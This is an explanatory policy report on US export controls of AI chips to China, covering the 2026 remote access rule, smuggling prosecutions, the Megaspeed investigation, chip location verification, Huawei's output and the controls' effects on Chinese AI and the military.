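The Secretary of Commerce can add countries in consultation with the Secretary of State or the President's National Security Adviser. The provision does not mention the Secretary of Defense, although the risk of diversion is one of the main things DTSA examines. Commerce can ask for Defense's advice, but the provision does not require it to.

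Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House staff who coordinate security policy, ordered and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Treasury's role shows that a department can have a large effect on the controls without taking part in the reviews. The announcement does not explain why BIS did not write the rule itself, or whether Defense helped to draft it.

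Defense can still review each application and appeal if it thinks a data centre's safeguards are too weak. The rule will probably send DTSA many more complicated cases about who owns and who rents a data centre, shortly after Congress cut the office's budget.

### First reactions

Some commercial effects came before the rule. US officials were already investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). By 13 November, bankers said about half the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stopped, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

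The research firm SemiAnalysis has since counted $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Delayed deals may still go ahead once operators have licences, so the eventual loss could be much smaller. SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and use foreign data centres mainly to run finished models. The treatment of unlinked sites would make that fairly practical.

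Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, at first responded cautiously. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the ministry planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements. Johari also asked Washington to clarify how licensing would work and what the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties. A few days before the rule came out, he had said Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips.

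Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was firmer on 1 December, telling parliament that Malaysia would accept US conditions on American companies but would not stop companies from China or elsewhere investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar was talking largely about chips made in Malaysia, while the new licence requirement concerns chips sent there, so his statement leaves open what Malaysia would do if BIS refused chips to a local data centre because of its Chinese customers.

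Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to facilitate American checks on companies there, though he said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. According to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026), Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its chip revenue to Singapore in 2025, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there. Most sales recorded in Singapore go straight to other countries. Wong thought the effect on that trade would be manageable and worried more about local companies that need the chips. On 17 November, Singapore's digital minister met BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, and the two governments agreed to work out practical arrangements for trusted users.

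### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could give BIS a firmer legal basis for controlling rented chips. ECRA refers to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so the November rule has to work through the delivery or changed use of a chip. A chip that stays in an American data centre has not been exported, so a Chinese company renting it there appears to fall outside the new requirement. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under ECRA, wherever the chip is. It would also make it harder for a court to find that BIS had exceeded its powers.

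The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it as pending on 4 December. The bill is not one of the three export control bills that The Business Times identified in the annual defence package, so it may need a separate Senate vote. Until the bill becomes law, a later administration could withdraw the remote access controls without congressional approval, as this one did with the Diffusion Rule.

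## How are the controls evaded, and how are they enforced?

Until November 2026, a company in Malaysia or Singapore could usually buy restricted AI chips without a US licence if it had no Chinese parent. A Chinese company that wanted to own such chips rather than rent them therefore needed a buyer who looked acceptable and a way to move the chips on undetected.

### How smugglers get chips to China

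Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and illegal exports. According to the Justice Department, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the chips were and where they were going, and received more than $50 million from China.

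Prosecutors charged other people in the same investigation with buying chips through intermediaries who named false end users in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers at American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, Sandkyan, and described the chips as ordinary computer parts. The Justice Department announced all this on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

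In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The four allegedly used a shell company called Janford Realtor, which had never dealt in property. Agents stopped two more shipments, one of ten computers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China. That figure comes from Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of an NBC report. It is more than 15 times the value in Hsu's case, but it is the prosecutors' allegation, whereas Hsu admitted guilt.

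### How many chips have reached China?

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls it "indisputable" that smugglers are diverting AI chips to China but says the exact volume is unknown.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to guess how many cases journalists and investigators haven't found.

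The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the trade to estimate that $1 billion worth of controlled chips reached China in three months of 2025. Senator Tom Cotton repeated the figure in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (Cotton (2025)). At $30,000 to $60,000 per chip, that would be about 17,000 to 33,000 chips, or 67,000 to 133,000 a year if the pace continued. The pace may have slowed, because those months followed the restriction on the H20, when Chinese buyers were probably unusually keen to find other chips.

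Both estimates are well below the roughly 580,000 Nvidia chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026. But smugglers can supply Blackwell chips, which BIS has not approved, and their customers don't have to report how they use the chips.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, shows how hard it can be to tell a smuggler from an unusual customer. The company registered in 2015 as 7Road International and took its current name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). Cotton describes it as a spin-off of a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, controlled Megaspeed until late 2023, when she transferred her ownership to another Singapore company, Swiftdata.

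Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner in November 2023, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Cotton's letter, which draws on a New York Times investigation, puts Megaspeed's purchases at nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in one year. That would be a little over $2 billion.

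Reuters later reviewed Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025. The table shows the largest orders that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed with Aivres, using figures from The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Aivres is a Californian supplier with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States has blacklisted.

| Equipment | Quantity | Listed price | Price of each | Approximate number of GPUs |
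|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 (Blackwell) modules | 249 | $804 million | $3.2 million | 17,900 |
| H100 servers | 3,450 | $843 million | $244,000 | 27,600 |
| H200 servers | 3,066 | $746 million | $243,000 | 24,500 |

The last column assumes that each H100 or H200 server holds eight GPUs, the usual number, and that each GB300 "module" is a full rack of 72, as its price suggests. On those assumptions, the orders would total about 70,000 GPUs for $2.4 billion. But Reuters could not establish which transactions the companies completed, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the licences that some sales may have needed.

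Alibaba may have paid for much of Megaspeed's equipment. The records list refundable deposits from Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Each deposit equals about $3.45 million per unit, slightly more than Speedmatrix agreed to pay for a GB300 module. If these were similar machines, Alibaba was depositing roughly the full price of computers that it could not have bought for itself without a licence. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that data centre companies often take such prepayments.

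The arrangement may have been legal, because BIS did not restrict renting until November 2026. Sending the chips on to China without a licence would have been illegal. Suppliers would also have needed a licence to sell to Megaspeed if its ultimate parent was Chinese, so it matters who really owns Swiftdata.

### The investigations

US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025, into possible false declarations about server purchases. In June 2025 officials from both countries inspected Megaspeed's premises in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department disclosed these steps in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, although they rarely comment on open investigations.

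According to the records, Speedmatrix ordered the GB300 modules in July 2025, after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Either a server supplier could still provide Nvidia's chips, or the order was never filled.

Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). On 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection, Commerce added Megaspeed, its Malaysian and Thai subsidiaries, Swiftdata and Apex to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which is enough for a listing but far from proof of a crime.

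Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it cooperated with US inspections. It has also hired an American law firm to count its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Alibaba calls Apex's listing "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

Days after the listing, Bloomberg reported, based on loan documents, that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Shanghai Shuoyao offered a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan of about $14 million, and the filings included the rack's serial number. A rack stands 2 metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had once said such systems were too big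 to smuggle.

The loan filings are good evidence that restricted hardware reached China, since a lender has reason to check that its collateral exists. They don't show that Megaspeed supplied it. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese computer maker, and that Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation.

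### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

The case became a political crisis in autumn 2026, when news organisations reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang. According to a New York Times report cited in Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang says he was unfaithful as Nvidia opens Megaspeed inquiry* (2026), US intelligence officials believe she is a Chinese intelligence asset. On 8 November, Jensen Huang told staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife, but did not name anyone. Nvidia's independent directors opened an inquiry into the Megaspeed allegations.

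Huang resigned on 12 November, and BIS issued its rule on remote access four days later. Nvidia's board at first declined his offer to return, but reinstated him on 23 November after Trump publicly called for his reinstatement. Trump said the administration had assured Nvidia that Huang's return raised no national security concerns (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

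Huang has since acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, but the more serious allegations remain unproven. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy, and China denies that she is. Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage. The Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed, but no authority has found that the company broke the export rules. Trump said Blanche had confirmed that the government had no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law.

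In a written statement to Congress on 1 December, Jensen Huang said he did not believe he had given Alice Huang confidential information. He also wrote that, "to the best of my knowledge", Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). In their own summary of a closed interview with him that day, House Republicans say that Alice Huang had unmonitored access, at least once, to his phone and computer in China, and that these held sensitive Nvidia information. They do not say that she copied anything.

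### End-use checks

An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign buyer. Most take place after shipment, to confirm that the goods are where they should be and the buyer is using them as promised. BIS completed 1,509 checks worldwide in 2023, according to GAO, and about 1,840 in fiscal year 2025.

An inspector can confirm that a chip was in a building one day, but the owner can move it the next week. US officials who visited a Malaysian data centre used by Megaspeed found controlled chips still in their boxes, according to Cotton's letter. This is suspicious because idle chips lose value quickly, but construction delays or a power shortage could also explain why the chips had not been installed.

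Checks in China are harder to arrange because they depend on the cooperation of China's commerce ministry, under a 2004 understanding between the two governments. GAO reported in June 2025 that US officers had to request a check in China within 180 days of the export, compared with up to five years elsewhere. For a licensed H200 exported to Shanghai on 1 March, the deadline would have been 28 August. A buyer could keep the chip at the approved location until then and move it later, with several years of useful life left.

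BIS has some leverage over a government that blocks its inspectors. Under a policy it adopted in October 2022, if the host government prevents a check on a foreign company for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes trade with it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List.

US investigators also need help from foreign police and customs officers, who in turn need information from Washington. AsiaOne reports that Singapore repeatedly asked the FBI and the Justice Department for help with its investigation into AI chip deals, but described the assistance as "limited".

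### BIS's staff and budget

BIS had 44 percent more funded enforcement positions in 2024 than in 2013, while its licensing staff hardly grew. Extra investigators help catch people who lie to the government, but licensing officers are the ones who might notice a suspicious buyer before the chips leave the country.

Congress raised BIS's budget from roughly $190 million in 2024 to about $235 million for fiscal year 2026. The new budget is less than a third of the listed price of Speedmatrix's GB300 order. The increase will also take time to improve enforcement, because new staff must learn the technology and the rules, and BIS has lost experienced people since early 2025.

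### Penalties and what sellers have to know

A person who deliberately breaks the export rules can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can impose civil penalties of $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also ban a company from exporting altogether. Prosecutors must prove that a violation was wilful, but BIS can often impose a civil penalty for an honest mistake.

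Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million. It had sold about $45 million of design tools to a Chinese customer that was a front for the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. Employees of its Chinese subsidiary knew who the real customer was. The penalty was about three times the value of the sales, though Cadence could easily afford it.

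Some rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge" that a buyer will misuse or divert the goods. As in the remote access rule, awareness of a high probability of this is enough, and officials can infer that awareness if the seller deliberately avoided finding out. BIS publishes "red flags" that should prompt questions, such as a buyer with little business background or a product that does not fit the buyer's work. Megaspeed had some warning signs. For example, its Singapore office showed no activity when reporters visited in October 2025 (Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*).

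That visit came after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, so investigators will want to know what Nvidia's staff saw and asked before then. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, how many chips it had sold the company or why it had stopped. He said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance.

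The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, accused Huang of "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*. Willful blindness can count as knowledge in export law, but Mast's charge is not a legal finding. A chief executive's poor memory in 2026 is also weak evidence of what the compliance staff knew in 2024.

This is harder to settle because Nvidia doesn't deal directly with many of the companies that use its chips. It often supplies server makers, which sell to data centre companies, which may rent the machines to someone else. Each seller has to check its own buyer, but perhaps none of them sees the whole chain.

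### Could a chip report where it is?

Some lawmakers want chips to help prove their own location. In the most discussed method, a trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that only it can produce. The server measures how long this takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time puts a limit on how far away the chip can be:

Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

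Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel there and back. Hainan, in southern China, is about 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer. In practice it would need about 19 or more, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre.

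A quick reply from a chip is strong evidence that it is near the server that contacted it, because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. The main way to fake a quick reply would be to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device near the server. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can also cause one. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. If a chip does not reply at all, it might be in China, broken, or in a data centre that keeps its machines off the internet for security.

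Location verification also cannot show who is using a chip. A chip in Johor would pass the test even if a Chinese company had rented it.

CSET concludes that the most practical system would combine this kind of test with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a cost that CSET calls "feasible but non-trivial". But CSET thinks the system's shortcomings have received too little attention, and recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS decides what to require.

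Chip companies worry that any new way to communicate with a chip could give hackers a way in. Data centre owners may not want an outsider to know where their machines are, particularly if they work for governments or banks. CSET suggests that a third party certified by BIS should run the servers. This would avoid conflicts of interest, but owners would still have to trust someone with the information. Foreign customers might also switch to chips from a country that does not track them. Chinese regulators have already discouraged companies from buying the H20 over alleged security flaws, and a tracking requirement would give them another argument.

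In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports it, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Three companies that develop location technology argue that verifying chips' locations would increase sales by speeding up export approvals, though they would profit from selling the technology.

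The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, and it is now part of the pending annual defence bill. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, in consultation with Defense, State and Energy. It would let Commerce choose periodic inspections instead of electronic tracking.

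Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. The committee's text applies only when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so chips already abroad would escape the requirement unless someone legally moved them again, which a smuggler has no reason to do.

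## Have the controls slowed China's AI and its military?

Supporters of the controls claim that China has less computing power because of them, that Chinese developers therefore build weaker AI, and that this holds back China's armed forces. The evidence is good on computing power and more mixed on AI models, and there is very little public evidence about the armed forces.

### How many AI chips can China make?

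In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch based this on how much memory the company could get from each source, because memory is Huawei's scarcest component.

| Chip | Where the memory comes from | Estimated number in 2026 |
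|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of these chips do not use HBM. The 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes per second, two-fifths of the H20's. Huawei designed it for the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt, which depends more on computing speed than on memory bandwidth.

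Epoch used total processing performance (TPP) to convert each company's output into a number of H100s. Huawei's chips come to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to about 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. At the extremes of Epoch's margin of error, the figure is at most 6 percent. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a figure of 1 to 2 percent from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, but that figure compares Huawei with all US production.

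By the same measure, the chips BIS had approved for China by May 2026 equal about 980,000 H100s, more than Huawei's output for the whole year. US licensing decisions can therefore affect China's chip supply as much as Huawei's production does, although Beijing has let in few of the approved chips.

SMIC makes most of Huawei's newest processors. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, it has to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest GPUs. SMIC also produces a smaller share of working chips than TSMC does. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Huawei Ascend chips, while TSMC takes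 about three for similar chips.

Even so, SMIC could probably make more processors than Huawei can find memory for. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and calculated that making the Ascend chips in its baseline forecast would take at most 20,000.

Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, is expanding its own HBM production. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Epoch estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

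Other Chinese companies design AI chips. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. But it needs the same wafers and memory as Huawei, so some of its growth would come at Huawei's expense.

### China's share of the world's computing power

Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records show roughly where the chips go. Using these records and estimates of Chinese production, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calculates that 72 percent of the AI computing power made since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China had about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many were weaker models.

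Other estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 percent. The lower figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, covers chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 and excludes smuggled chips. The higher figure is from AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which complicates the estimates because developers can use these chips even though they are neither in China nor owned by a Chinese company. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because much of the country's computing infrastructure is hidden from outsiders. Even if the true share were twice Epoch's estimate, the United States would remain far ahead.

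The controls' share of the gap is harder to estimate, because Chinese companies also have less money. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025, and that computing power cost them about 60 percent more than it would have without controls. Together, these estimates imply a gap in computing power of about 6.4 times (4 × 1.6). Without the higher price, the gap would still be 4 times, so on these figures smaller budgets account for more of it than the controls do.

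That calculation probably understates the effect of the controls, because companies spend less when there is less to buy. Tencent said in November 2025 that it would invest less than planned that year because it could not get enough AI chips. But the budgets do differ. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

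### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models less than a year behind the best American ones. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts the lag at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese developers may find themselves up to nine months behind as restrictions tighten.

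The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found Anthropic's top model led its Chinese counterpart by only 2.7 percent. That is a gap in scores, and a developer only a few points lower can still be many months behind if the best models improve slowly on a particular test. The Index also came out before the strongest American models of late 2026.

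A lag of six to nine months is small for developers with about a seventh of the computing power. One reason is that the leading company pays for the failed experiments, and those behind can learn from what it publishes. Chinese developers have also had American help, much of it unintended. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh lists smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a better one). The measured lag therefore reflects the controls as they worked in practice, including their gaps.

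Chinese developers say they are short of chips. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less knowledge of the world than leading proprietary models because it had been trained with less computing power. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference that serving existing customers used up most of the company's computing power, leaving little for research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Companies that want state support have a reason to complain of shortages, but DeepSeek gained nothing obvious by admitting a weakness in its own product.

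The lag between the best models may also be a poor measure of the controls' main effect. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares computing power to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many or sell them cheaply. On this view, the controls should do less to stop a single training run than to limit how many customers a Chinese company can serve and how many experiments it can try. Epoch found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, which fits this view, though low prices in China could also explain it.

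### Why both sides cited DeepSeek

Much of the argument in 2025 was about two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, which came out in December 2024 and January 2025. R1 performed close to the best American models of the time. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, far fewer than American companies were using. Opponents said this showed that the controls did not work, or even that scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

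Supporters of the controls pointed out that Nvidia could sell the H800 to China only because of a gap in the 2022 rule that BIS closed a year later. They also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

Both readings fit the facts, since nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with ten times as many chips. DeepSeek's later experience with Chinese chips is more informative. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese chips have improved since then. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that they already run popular models and are beginning to train some.

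### What the Chinese military buys

Chinese military units publish notices of some of their purchases, and researchers have searched these for the names of chips. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 CSET study by Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu, examined 24 contracts that military units and state-owned arms companies awarded in 2020. It identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Xilinx, and found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips.

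The purchases continued after the 2022 controls. In January 2024 Reuters reported that the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university with close military ties that is on the Entity List, had bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a model. A military unit in Wuxi had sought three A100s and one H100. In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models. It also found patents in which researchers with military ties described using A100s, but it could not tell whether they had acquired the chips before the ban.

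These records support the view that the Chinese military prefers American chips, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the controls have limited what it can do. Public notices leave out secret purchases, a tender shows only what a unit wanted to buy, and the quantities are tiny. All 97 chips in the CSET study would fit in 13 ordinary servers, and export controls are unlikely to stop a determined government from getting that many.

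Many military uses need few or no advanced chips. For example, a naval laboratory might need only a week on one eight-GPU server to train a model that finds ships in satellite photographs. That is 1,344 GPU-hours, about one two-thousandth of what DeepSeek used for V3. Once trained, such a model can run on a small chip inside a drone. Missile guidance and radar mostly use even simpler chips, many of which China can make itself.

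The Chinese military can also get chips ahead of commercial buyers. Epoch's estimates imply that China had computing power equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. A military programme that needed 1,000 H100s would use 0.05% of that, so a national shortage that seriously hurts Alibaba could leave a weapons laboratory unaffected.

Chips may not be the Chinese military's main problem in adopting AI. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 CSET study of Chinese defence writing, found that Chinese experts also worried about poor data, unreliable sensors and communications, and the difficulty of testing AI systems for war.

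The controls more plausibly affect China's military through large general-purpose models, which could help plan operations, write software or find flaws in an enemy's computer networks. The Chinese military would probably get these models from civilian developers. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so any army can download them. If the controls keep China's best civilian models six to nine months behind, they may keep its military's models behind too. That delay could matter a great deal in cyber operations, where a unit can start using a better model the day it arrives, though it would matter little for a new aircraft, which takes years to introduce.

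### Do the controls help Huawei?

One argument for selling chips to China is that the controls speed up its effort to replace American technology. Chinese internet companies used to choose Nvidia's chips even though their government wanted them to buy Chinese ones. Critics of the controls, including Jensen Huang, say the restrictions gave Huawei customers that the Chinese government had been unable to get for it.

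Huawei's sales have grown. It expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, and Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has "dropped to zero". Analysts expect Chinese designs to supply 90 percent of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. DeepSeek plans to order Huawei chips for a data centre of roughly one gigawatt, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

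The Chinese government has also supported domestic chipmakers with funding and purchasing rules. The third round of its national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in 2024, about as much as the first two rounds together. In November 2025, Reuters reported that officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to become self-sufficient. The chip fund dates from 2014, and the *Made in China 2025* plan, released in 2015, set a target for China to supply 70 percent of its own core components and materials by 2025. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before BIS restricted GPUs.

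An earlier ban on processor sales gives some support to both sides. In 2015 the United States blocked sales of Intel processors to four Chinese supercomputing centres. A year later China had the world's fastest supercomputer, built with Chinese processors. But Chinese engineers had been developing that family of processors for about a decade, so the ban cannot have started the work, though it may have encouraged their use.

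Beijing's ambitions before 2022 explain why it paid for chip factories, but not why private companies changed suppliers. The critics are probably right that the controls contributed to this. But market share is weak evidence that Chinese chips are successfully replacing American ones. If American chips disappear from a market, Chinese companies can supply 90 percent of what remains while their customers have less computing power than before. For now, Huawei is short of memory, so extra orders do little for its output until Chinese suppliers can make more HBM. The controls on chipmaking tools and memory therefore limit how much Huawei can benefit from the market that the chip controls opened.

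The longer-term effect depends on how quickly Chinese production grows. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, models the gap between the computing power in the United States and the computing power Chinese firms can use, including from chips abroad. "Looser controls" here means letting Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers, and "tighter controls" means strictly enforcing restrictions on renting and smuggling and withdrawing the H200 licences.

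| US policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Tighter controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns, but the comparison assumes that American policy does not affect how fast Chinese production grows. If tighter controls cause Chinese production to grow fast instead of slowly, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, and the only benefit of tighter controls is a larger lead before then. The argument over substitution is largely about how much American policy can change the growth of Chinese production.

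### What would settle the argument?

Every estimate of the controls' effect compares China with a hypothetical China that had free access to American chips after 2022. The Institute for Progress calculated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would make 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power in 2026 as China would get. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7, depending partly on how many chips Chinese companies bought. Because Beijing restricts H200 imports, the lower ratios look unrealistic, at least for 2026.

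Huawei's chip output in 2027 should help show how well the controls are working. If Epoch is right about memory, output will stall that year once the stockpile is gone. If output keeps doubling with Chinese HBM, China is replacing foreign memory faster than supporters of the controls expect. Investigators can check where the parts came from by taking the chips apart, as they did with the Ascend 910C, where they found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

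Prices would be useful evidence too. If the controls create a real shortage, renting an H100 should cost more in China than elsewhere, and the difference should grow when enforcement tightens. Another useful sign would be Chinese developers choosing the Ascend over the H200 to train their best models when they could freely use either. Epoch finds that they still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

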